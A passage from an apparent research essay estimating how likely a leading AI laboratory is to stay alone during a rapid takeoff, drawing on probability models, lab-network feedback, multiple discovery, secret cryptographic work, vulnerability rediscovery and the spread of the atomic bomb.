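Unequal compute matters less than one might expect. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan calculates that a laboratory that halves the share of its compute going to research finishes the takeoff in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is this short because the laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches the harder levels. The same paper considers laboratories that publish every finding immediately. They would all have the same findings to build on, so none could get ahead, however much compute it had. In practice, laboratories publish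 late and leave things out, so publication would reduce the leader's advantage without removing it.

### The chance that nobody else arrives in time

Gan's model has one follower with a known lag. In practice there may be several, and nobody knows their lags in advance. The following illustrative calculation shows how the number of followers changes the odds.

Let *T* be the time the leader needs, after reaching the capability, to make its position secure. Suppose there are *n* followers, and that each one's lag is random with an average of *m* months. The simplest assumption is an exponential distribution, in which a follower that has not yet arrived is equally likely to arrive in any coming month. The chance that a given follower takes longer than *T* is then exp(−*T*/*m*). If the lags are independent, the chance that all of them take longer is

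exp(−nT/m)

If four followers each have an average lag of 12 months, the first one arrives after three months on average. The probability that the leader is still alone is 72% after one month, 37% after three months and 14% after six. If the leader needed 18 months, the length of Gan's whole takeoff, the probability of being alone throughout would be about 0.2%. A single follower with an average lag of three months would give the same probabilities.

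The exponential assumption understates the leader's chance of being alone in the first weeks. It gives each follower about an 8% chance of arriving within a month, even though training a large model and putting it to work takes time. If every follower needed at least two months, plus another ten on average, the leader would certainly be alone after one month and would have a 67% chance of being alone after three.

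The assumption that the lags are independent probably matters more. Followers rely on the same published papers and the same few chip manufacturers, and they may all be waiting for the same missing idea, so all of them are likely to be late if it is hard to find and may be early if it leaks. In the three-month case, each follower has a 78% chance of not having arrived. That figure could be the average of two equally likely situations, one where the idea stays secret and the chance is 95% for each follower, and one where it leaks and the chance is 61%. The probability that all four have still not arrived is then 0.95⁴, or 81%, in the first situation and 0.61⁴, or 14%, in the second. The average is 48%, compared with 37% when the lags are independent.

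Each follower is as slow as before, but a single winner is now more likely. If the lags are independent, the leader wins alone only when all four happen to be long enough, whereas lags that rise and fall together can all be long for the same reason. In the extreme case, all four followers share a single lag and are no more likely to prevent a lone winner than one follower would be. Similarly, ten laboratories that depend on the same source of chips and ideas may do much less to prevent a single winner than ten separate efforts would.

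*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the contest without arrival times. It gives the front-runner a chance of winning of 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. This formula applies when both sides observe a moratorium, and a side that races while its rival pauses gets an extra boost. The chance is 50% with no lead, 73% when the lead equals the uncertainty, and 95% when the lead is three times as large. The loser's payoff depends on *W*, the size of the winner's advantage, so the loser may be ruined or hardly harmed. The formula is convenient for studying incentives, but it assumes that there is one winner, so it cannot show whether a second actor also succeeds. The value of σ is also unknown.

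### When exchange between groups drives the growth

In Gan's model, the follower learns from the leader but not the reverse. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, lets improvements spread in every direction. It begins with a single research group, whose reproduction number, *g*/σ, has a threshold at 1, much like Yudkowsky's *k*. *g* is how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research, after losses in testing, training and deployment, and σ here means the rate at which further progress gets harder.

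With several groups, an improvement in one can also speed up research in the others, through published work, shared software or staff who change jobs. In an invented example, two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and an improvement of size 1 in either one also produces an improvement of 0.3 in the other. Working alone, a laboratory turns an improvement of size 1 into 0.8, then 0.64, and the effect dies out. If both start with an improvement of size 1 and exchange results, each has 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 after one development cycle and 1.21 after two. The pair therefore has a reproduction number of 1.1 and can sustain growth that neither laboratory could sustain alone. For larger networks, Burtsev calculates the corresponding number by putting all the internal and external effects into a matrix and taking its spectral radius, the factor by which improvements across the whole network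 eventually multiply in each cycle.

Burtsev then compares three ways of organising AI development. Each has three groups, and their research effort is measured against a common reference level. The delay is the time before an improvement speeds up research. AGI (artificial general intelligence, or broad competence across many tasks) and superintelligence are fixed points on a capability scale, and the times given are for the first group to reach them.

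| Scenario | Groups on their own | Effort | Delay in years | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | Leader at 1, others below | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | All below 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | All below 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

In the global competition scenario, rival blocs put in 20% more effort than the reference, and improvements pass between them slowly and unevenly. At the start, no bloc reaches the threshold alone, but transfers between the leading blocs bring the network to about 1.15. AGI arrives after 8.97 years and superintelligence 4.45 years later. The extra effort makes this the fastest route to AGI. The open ecosystem gets from AGI to superintelligence faster, even though its members put in the least effort, because they share more of what they find.

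The dates deserve little weight. Burtsev set the baseline, which has no feedback, so that AGI would arrive around 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys. The strengths of the feedback and of the transfers are illustrative and not based on direct measurements. The mechanism is more informative because it gives a precise condition under which Hanson's picture of shared growth applies, which is that the groups are below the threshold separately and above it together.

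Under that condition, a leader that isolates itself to protect its secrets loses part of what drives its own growth. If it can take from others without giving anything back, it avoids this loss for a while, but its rivals then have less to offer it. The condition may not last. Burtsev assumes that as AI becomes more capable, more of each improvement carries over to the next system, which raises every group's own reproduction number. Progress also gets harder, which lowers that number. A leader might therefore depend on the network early in the takeoff and be able to continue alone later.

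### Theft, sabotage and a leader that stops the others

In Gan's model, the follower gains about a tenth of the gap each month through leaked knowledge. Stealing the leader's model weights could close nearly the whole gap in a day. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out other states' intelligence services, so China might get the most advanced capabilities right after the companies do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a huge lead is unlikely if states can always steal the leader's model and are skilled at using and improving it.

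Gan's equations show how much depends on that proviso. Suppose the main follower draws level by stealing the leader's model at month 12, when the leader is at 0.29. Six months later the leader reaches 1, but the follower reaches only about 0.47, compared with 0.36 if it had stolen nothing. The follower has the leader's weights but not its research capacity, so it immediately starts falling behind again as the leader keeps accelerating. A second theft shortly before the leader finished would matter much more, and so would a single theft by a rival with plenty of chips.

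The follower in Gan's model also keeps to a set course whatever the leader does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points to an older literature on research races in which firms watch each other and respond. A firm may rush to pre-empt its rival. A laggard may become discouraged and give up, which would make a lone winner more likely, or it may leapfrog the leader, which would make the first leader's position less safe. Firms can respond in these ways only if they know how their progress compares. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that they see a rival's internal progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its models. If so, by the time a follower learned that it had lost the race, it might be too late to change its plans.

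The same paper mentions proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat of sabotage. A country that could wreck the leader's data centres could prevent a single winner without catching up. In Gan's equations, compute only grows, on a schedule that no actor can change, so they cannot represent the sudden loss of compute that sabotage would cause. They also cannot represent a leader pulling ahead peacefully by using its early profits to buy up the chips its rivals need.

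The equations do not show whether the leader could stop the others. In the main version of Gan's model, the race ends when the first project reaches 1 on the capability index, because Gan explicitly assumes that the winner then removes the danger from the other project, for example through a "defensive intervention". In the alternative version, the follower continues until it reaches 1 too. Choosing between the versions requires knowing what a system at 1 can do to a rival at 0.36 that still has its own data centres, army and perhaps nuclear weapons, which cannot be determined from a capability index.

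## How often inventions are made twice

In Gan's model, a follower that learns nothing from the leader still advances steadily through its own research. A real follower might get stuck if the leader's progress came from an idea that nobody else had. That is less likely if people working independently often arrive at the same invention, and sociologists and historians have argued for over a century about how often they do.

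### The lists of multiple discoveries

The classic evidence that inventions are inevitable is a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. Two Columbia University sociologists, Ogburn and Thomas, published it in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay by the writer Kevin Kelly, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. The steamboat had five claimants. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

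By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260 of these "multiples". He argued that they are the normal pattern, and that discoveries with only one discoverer need explaining. He thought many of those would have been multiples if someone had not published first. Once one scientist publishes, the others usually stop, and no record remains of what they were about to find. As the historian John Hedley Brooke recounts, Merton pointed to scientists' anxiety to be first, which makes sense only if they expect rivals to get there soon.

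The lists have a weakness that Merton himself described. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they cannot tell how many competent people must work on it before a solution becomes likely within a given time. Merton worried that funders would cut "wasteful" duplication until only one or two teams were working on each problem, and that some discoveries might then never be made. The high cost of chips could have a similar effect on AI by leaving only a few projects able to look for the leader's method.

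Critics also doubt that all the entries are real multiples. The conservation of energy is a standard example, but *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn's objection that its supposed co-discoverers had not discovered the same thing. Some inventors were not independent either. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made.

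That example comes from *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, in which Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, tried to replace the lists with a proper sample. He took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for other inventors of each. He left out efforts that seemed purely derivative, though he often had to guess. Somebody else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt for 105 of the inventions (55%), and had succeeded or come close for 72 (38%). The rates were similar for chemical, mechanical and electrical inventions, and there was no clear change over time in how often others had tried. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, writes that surveys show almost all significant new technologies to be simultaneous or nearly simultaneous inventions, but Potter's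 sample doesn't support a share that high.

A simple chance model shows how far 38% is from inevitability. Suppose that many people each have a small chance of making a given invention, and that on average μ of them succeed. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* successes is

μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

Among the inventions that at least one person makes, the share with two or more inventors is 1 − μ/(e^μ − 1). This share is 38% when μ is about 0.89. The chance that nobody succeeds is then e^(−0.89), or 41%. In this model, that is also the chance that an invention would have gone unmade if its inventor had never tried. Many inventions can therefore depend on one person even when multiples are common.

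The 41% is probably too high for inventions that many people were pursuing, because the model ignores rivals who gave up when they heard that someone else had succeeded. It also wrongly treats all inventions as equally hard to find. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, analysed over 40 million journal articles and counted papers as the same discovery if they independently displaced the same older paper, meaning that later researchers cited the new papers instead of the old one. The number of discoverers per discovery had a long tail that a Poisson distribution does not predict, although the results supported Merton's broader view that discoveries come from their historical context. However, *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that one missing citation can swing the measure they used from one end of its scale to the other.

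### How often scientists are beaten to a result

Researchers have also measured how often two teams reach the same result at about the same time, and they find much lower rates. The economist Matt Clancy reviews this work in *How common is independent discovery?* In one of the earliest studies, Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966. Of these, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%.

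Structural biology provides better data, because researchers deposit their protein structures in a shared database before they publish. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these deposits to find teams that had been working on the same protein without a published result to copy. They found such teams for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Another group looked for technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine and that later papers used. Of 3,488 such terms, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year, though this includes cases where one author used the term in two papers.

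Patents give a far lower figure. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to whoever had invented first, and held a proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. The patent office decided 1,329 of these cases between 1998 and 2014. Even if all of them were true double inventions, they amount to about 0.02% of the 6.3 million patents applied for over a similar period. Few patents cover anything that other people would be racing to invent, so this rate is a poor guide to important technologies.

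Clancy uses these rates to estimate roughly how likely it is that somebody else would have made a discovery later. If the chance of rediscovery is 2 to 3% a year, the probability that nobody else has made the discovery after twenty years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, it falls to 12%. He thinks the higher rate may be closer to the truth for ideas that look important in advance, since these attract more people. Proteins that several teams had worked out received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others, and the most popular group of related proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group.

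This probably explains most of the difference between Clancy's 2 to 3% and Potter's 38%, because Potter looked only at major inventions. He also set no time limit, so his multiples could be years apart. Francisco Salvá proposed an electric telegraph in 1804, and Samuel Morse began work on his in 1832, apparently without knowing of the earlier efforts. Rediscovery can take decades even when the first discoverer publishes. According to *Re-inventing Willis*, the statistician Udny Yule described a model of random growth in 1925, Enrico Fermi reinvented it in 1949, and two researchers studying the internet reinvented it again in 1999.

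Clancy concludes that the major advances in science and technology would happen without any one discoverer, but that the minor ones would not. Automating AI research is a major advance in this sense, since several companies are openly trying to do it. A particular training method that makes it work might be a minor one, and others might not find it for years. But a follower could use a different method that does the same job. Carl Gustaf de Laval built a steam turbine in 1882, and Charles Parsons built a different type in 1884. Studies of identical discoveries would miss pairs like this, so they understate how often a competitor catches up.

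Researchers who are cut off from one another are less likely to find the same things. After the First World War began, scientists' citations to recent work from the other side fell by 85%, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years, and nobody he asked in America could help. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. If a leader in AI stopped publishing, its followers might also work in different directions, although they would have its products to study, and the mathematicians mostly had none.

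### Discoveries made in secret

Most of these discoverers wanted to publish. A laboratory that hid the method behind its self-improving AI would be more like an intelligence agency. Cryptography has two well-documented cases of such agencies keeping a discovery secret until outsiders rediscovered it.

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. With public-key cryptography, the recipient instead publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that is needed to read it. James Ellis of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ showed in January 1970 that this was possible in principle, but he had no practical method. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found one, which relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy while recovering them from the product is very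 hard. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, soon found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can listen to.

GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997. By then, academics in the United States had discovered all of it independently, and it was protecting payments on the internet. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method of key agreement in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed essentially the same system as Cocks in 1977.

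Differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking codes, stayed secret for longer. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences affect the coded output, which can reveal the key. IBM's researchers knew of the method by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard, and they made the cipher resistant to it. The US National Security Agency already knew about it too. After discussions with the agency, IBM kept quiet, because explaining the design would have revealed the attack. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990, and Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers at IBM, confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994.

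| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Almost 7 years |
| A practical public-key cipher | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Key agreement over an open line | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Almost 3 years |
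| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

The second case gives more reason to doubt that followers would catch up quickly. The government published the full cipher in the 1970s, and many researchers suspected that its unexplained design choices hid something. Even so, well over a decade passed before anybody published the principle behind the design. An AI company that sells access to a model reveals much less about it than the government revealed about the cipher.

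However, very few people outside governments studied cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas thousands of well-paid researchers now work on AI. With that many cryptographers, the intervals might have been much shorter. GCHQ also made little use of its discovery, so its lead of several years gave it no lasting advantage.

Two cases are too few to establish a typical interval, and they are a biased sample. In both, the secret came out only after outsiders had published the same idea, when there was little reason left to hide it. If an agency made a discovery in 1975 that nobody has repeated, that discovery is probably still secret and so missing from any list. The record therefore overstates how reliably outsiders rediscover secrets, by an unknown amount.

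### Software vulnerabilities

A sample of software flaws comes closer to including secrets that nobody else found. Governments and criminals collect vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker break into a system, and want to know how soon somebody else will find the same ones.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND examined a private collection of more than 200 such flaws and the code for exploiting them. Outsiders had found and disclosed under 1% of the flaws within ninety days of their discovery, and about 5.7% within a year. The flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average.

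*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, gave a much higher estimate in the same year. It covered more than 4,300 reported flaws in the Firefox and Chromium browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption software OpenSSL, and found that 15 to 20% of them were discovered independently by at least two parties within a year. For Android, the rate was about 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

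The results differ mainly because the studies covered different kinds of flaw. Herr and colleagues counted flaws reported to the software's makers. Many researchers search these popular programs with the same automated tools, often for a reward, so they tend to find the same flaws. The RAND collection belonged to people who wanted the flaws to stay secret and had reason to prefer obscure ones. Ablon and Bogart could also recognise a rediscovery only when somebody made it public, so they would have missed a second intelligence agency that found the same flaw and told nobody.

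A secret AI method could resemble either kind of flaw. If it is the natural next step for anyone with a strong model and many chips, rival laboratories will probably find it quickly, as Android researchers do with common flaws. If it depends on an unusual insight, the RAND figures are a better guide, and the method could stay secret for years. The published evidence discussed later, on how quickly laboratories re-create one another's methods, mostly covers methods that someone else found.

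### The claim that full automation is inevitable

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, including AI, in roughly the same order whatever anybody chooses. They cite familiar cases of repeated invention, such as the process for smelting aluminium that an American and a Frenchman found separately in 1886. They also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency, street grids and professional armies. For AI, they infer from the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

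They accept that societies can hold back a technology when it has good substitutes or when its advantages would take decades to appear. But they think attempts to stop a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. AI that replaces workers entirely would be such a technology, since it would outcompete AI that assists them. A company that declined to build it would therefore only leave the work to others.

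Mechanize gains if people believe this, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago emphasizes this motive, arguing that a company short of talent needs recruits to think their choice makes no difference. Drago has an interest too, since he co-founded an AI company and wants researchers to build tools that keep people in work, but neither motive shows whether the argument is right.

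Drago's historical objections are more useful. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts. The Romans made an exceptionally durable concrete that nobody could reproduce for nearly two thousand years. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nothing as complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century AD. A modern example is the maser, the forerunner of the laser. An article by Potter, excerpted by (Roughly) Daily, describes how its ingredients existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them.

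Drago adds that the theory may be impossible to refute. Whenever people have failed to develop a technology, the theory's defenders can say that it was not decisive enough or that it will arrive eventually. He also argues that modern AI arrived sooner because of choices people made. Google published the transformer design when it could have kept it secret, and donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return.

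His ancient examples do not show that followers would fail to copy a visible success today, because the Romans had no rival companies racing to match their concrete. But he is right that the record does not support a fixed order or timetable. Barnett and colleagues have a stronger case for the narrower claim that when one developer gains a large advantage from AI, others will try to gain the same advantage.

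*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini, examines where such confidence comes from. It covers claims that AI will transform society rather than whether a second developer would match the first, but the reasoning is similar. The paper calls a claim "strong" if it treats the outcome as certain and "weak" if it treats it as likely. In 1983, the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge was already surer that superhuman technology would arrive than of how it would come about. The paper traces strong claims to beliefs about the direction of history, which technical knowledge cannot prove. Sceptics make similar leaps. One fitted a curve to early data on internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

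Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in inevitability can be self-reinforcing, because people who think a transformation is coming feel pressure to reach it first. If every laboratory expects its rivals to automate AI research anyway, none has a reason to hold back, and their shared expectation helps bring the automation about.

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that efforts to stop a technology only delay it, a delay could decide who ends up in control. They report that the first British and German jet engines ran within weeks of each other in the spring of 1937, but a German jet aircraft flew in August 1939 and a British one not until May 1941. That 21-month gap did not decide the war, but it is longer than the whole takeoff in Gan's scenario, and a leader in AI might need only a few months to secure its position. At Clancy's higher rate of 10% a year, the chance that somebody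 else makes a given discovery is 88% over twenty years but only about 5% over six months. The rate would have to be 75% a year to give an even chance within six months, far above any that these studies found. AI laboratories pursuing the same goal with similar tools may well reach that rate, but the evidence for this has to come from how closely they have followed one another so far.

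## How the atomic bomb spread

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, on 29 August 1949 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). Writers on AI often use this race as a parallel, and historians now know a good deal about what the Soviet Union learned from the United States and when. Unlike GCHQ's secret discoveries, the bomb became public knowledge when Hiroshima was bombed in August 1945, so everybody knew there was something to copy.

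An atomic bomb brings together enough fissile material (uranium-235 or plutonium, whose atoms split in a chain reaction) before the heat blows it apart. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, as in a gun. The bomb tested in New Mexico and the one dropped on Nagasaki used implosion, in which a shell of ordinary explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium to set off the chain reaction. Implosion is much harder to engineer, but the gun method does not work with plutonium from a reactor, because stray neutrons start the reaction too early.

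### What the Soviet project learned, and from where

The first thing Soviet leaders learned was that a bomb was possible. American officials had begun without knowing this. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) recounts that Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, set up three committees of scientists and asked President Roosevelt to approve a large effort only after the third committee reported that a bomb was feasible.

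Soviet researchers first read about American and German work on atomic energy in a 1940 New York Times article, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), and in September 1941 a spy in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb. But Soviet leaders did little with such reports for most of the war, and Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. The proof that a bomb worked probably mattered more to the people who controlled the money than to Soviet physicists, who already thought a bomb was possible.

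Five days after Hiroshima, the American government published an official history of its bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. The Smyth Report, named after its author, the physicist Henry Smyth, described the gun method and the ways of producing fissile material in general terms, and left out implosion. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay based on historians' work and decrypted Soviet cables, gives several reasons for the release. Officials believed a democratic public ought to know about the bomb, and that the Soviets would easily learn most of it anyway. They also hoped one authorised account would stop tens of thousands of former employees from telling their own stories.

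General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the most technical secrets were the ones worth protecting. His critics thought a rival would save more time by knowing the general outline, and the historian Michael Gordin judges that the critics were closer to the truth. Soviet engineers used the Smyth Report as a guide to the methods of separating uranium, a list of problems to solve, and a textbook for the thousands of people who joined the Soviet project without knowing any nuclear engineering.

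Spies filled in much of what the Smyth Report omitted. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, although they made up less than 0.1% of the project's employees. The most important were Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory who acted mainly from political conviction. In June 1945, Fuchs handed over a description and a detailed diagram of the implosion bomb. Soviet intelligence also got the design from a second spy. This reassured Soviet scientists who worried that the Americans had planted false information and who had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. Other spies supplied plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, data on a Canadian reactor and 162 micrograms of uranium-235.

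The implosion design also helped the Soviets get around a shortage of high-grade uranium ore, which the United States and Britain had tried to buy up worldwide. Separating enough uranium-235 for a gun bomb from the poorer ore that was left would have been slow and expensive, but the Soviets could use that ore to make plutonium for an implosion bomb. By failing to protect the design, the United States and Britain had weakened their control of the material.

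The Soviet project had to supply everything else itself. Between 1939 and 1941, Soviet physicists had made much progress in working out the conditions for a chain reaction, so they could understand what the spies sent. The government obtained uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, as The New York Review of Books describes, and used prison labour to mine newly found deposits in Central Asia.

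### How much time the spies saved

David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is a leading history of the Soviet project, reports that the best estimates have the Soviet Union building a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from spies. By those estimates, spying saved two or three years and cut the American lead by roughly a third to two-fifths. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that it saved about two years.

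Gordin is less sure that spying saved any time. Soviet scientists checked and rechecked everything they received, which took so much work that he considers the question open, though he accepts that the spies removed a lot of uncertainty. But the essay on nuclear espionage argues that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. It calls Holloway's figure believable, though the figure seems to be a subjective guess.

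The project's leaders give some support to both sides. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the first Soviet bomb, later said that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. But MacKenzie (1996) notes in *Knowing Machines* that Fuchs's data and the Smyth Report gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel. This information probably saved effort more by helping the team avoid dead ends than by reducing its laboratory work.

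Even a short delay in the Soviet bomb might have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he expected his new bomb to deter the Americans from intervening. But the Communists had also won the civil war in China in those two years, so it is uncertain whether a later Soviet bomb would have prevented the Korean War.

Stolen information can also be wrong. In 1946, Fuchs passed on early American ideas for the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. In a 1952 memorandum, the physicist Hans Bethe disputed what he called the "apparently widespread" belief that this information could have led the Soviets straight to a usable weapon (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). He argued that American work had shown by 1950 that every important point of the early programme was mistaken, so a project that relied on it would have failed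 in the same way. According to Physics Today, Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's chief advocate, answered that the Soviets might well have advanced much further than the Americans. If Bethe was right, Fuchs gave the Soviets little useful help with their first hydrogen bomb, which they tested in 1953.

### Why the plans were not enough

The founders of Los Alamos expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. In May 1942, its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. The staff had to learn how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, how to set off the whole explosive shell at almost the same instant, and how to make crucibles that molten plutonium would not corrode.

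Much of what they learned was tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and the sociologist Graham Spinardi, his co-author on the chapter about the bomb, argue that anyone who has only documents must develop this skill again, and that this may be no easier the second time. The two compared several later projects to see whether this had happened.

The Soviet team had Fuchs's diagram and Stalin's full backing, but its copy took four years, slightly longer than the American original. When Khariton requested 70 people for his design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. His scientists had little experience of production, so in 1948 the government brought in a senior mechanical engineer to run it.

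British scientists had a better start, since more than twenty of them had worked at Los Alamos. When the United States stopped sharing nuclear information in 1946, these scientists wrote a manual for the bomb from memory, but building the bomb still took five years. In 1944, planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to handle all British atomic work, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff. None of the Los Alamos veterans knew how to make the crucibles. Missing skills explain only part of the delay, because Britain also had less money for producing fissile material, and other parts of the government were unwilling to release skilled workers.

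The Livermore laboratory, which the United States founded in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, had access to all of the older laboratory's papers. Its first two bombs failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Livermore had deliberately tried a new nuclear material instead of copying a proven design, so these failures are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than is often claimed. By contrast, MacKenzie and Spinardi found that other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded.

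Their other main evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. Designers said that even computer programs of up to a million lines could not fully predict an explosion, and that a newcomer needed at least five years to become useful. They had an interest in saying so, because it was an argument against a ban on nuclear testing. Expert judgement also matters most for small, advanced weapons, since a larger, simpler bomb can tolerate more error. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people prepared to take short cuts might assemble a crude device fairly quickly.

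Dennis reaches a similar conclusion, that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but doesn't stop it. He cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan plans for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. The help seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its scientists still had to learn how to build the weapon.

According to dates collected by MacKenzie and Spinardi, the United States took about three years to go from starting a weapons programme to testing a bomb. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain and France five each, China about nine and India about ten. All of these followers took longer than the United States, although they knew more at the outset. Most were also poorer or gave the work a lower priority, so their slower progress does not mean that the knowledge was useless. But it does show that a follower can still need years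 to build something even when it knows exactly what it wants to build.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, the Livermore laboratory set out to discover how far a country could get toward building a bomb without secret information. American officials called the next state to acquire the bomb the "Nth country". The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon using only published literature. Robert Selden joined them the following year, and Pipkorn later left. All three were among the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates but had no background in weapons design (National Security Archive, 2025).

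Senior staff at Livermore stood in for the support teams a real country would have, doing some calculations and tests on request. All technical questions and answers had to be in writing so that facial expressions wouldn't give anything away. The physicists could have finished a gun bomb design much sooner, but they chose implosion because it was more efficient and, they admitted, more interesting. They submitted their design in December 1966. The whole effort had taken three person-years, according to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967).

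James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, later told Dobson and Selden that their bomb would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) doubts that this remark is conclusive, because it was recalled decades later and censors removed the parts of the report that would show whether the design was sound. In the surviving fragments, two Livermore physicists write that their own calculations disagreed with the team's, and that the team's confidence in the expected power of the explosion was unwarranted.

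More recently released records suggest more strongly that the experiment succeeded. A State Department notice from the time refers to "a workable nuclear weapons design", and Frank told officials at briefings that the experiment had succeeded. However, these judgements came from the laboratory itself, and nobody built the bomb. A few good physicists could probably produce a plausible design by the mid-1960s, although they could not be sure how well it would work.

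Producing the plutonium would have been a much bigger job. The report estimated that a suitable reactor and its processing plants would cost $60 million, and that running them would take several hundred people, 100 tons of uranium and about $10 million a year. The physicists also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it. But they thought that twenty years of published research and the knowledge that a bomb could work gave them an advantage over the people at Los Alamos.

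### Whether copying has become harder

Scholars of international relations have often assumed that latecomers have what *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) calls an "advantage of backwardness", because they can use the leader's research without paying for it. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that this is much less true than it used to be. In the years before the First World War, Germany matched the Dreadnought, a British battleship that had made older ones obsolete. Gilli and Gilli contrast this with China's struggle to match American jet fighters.

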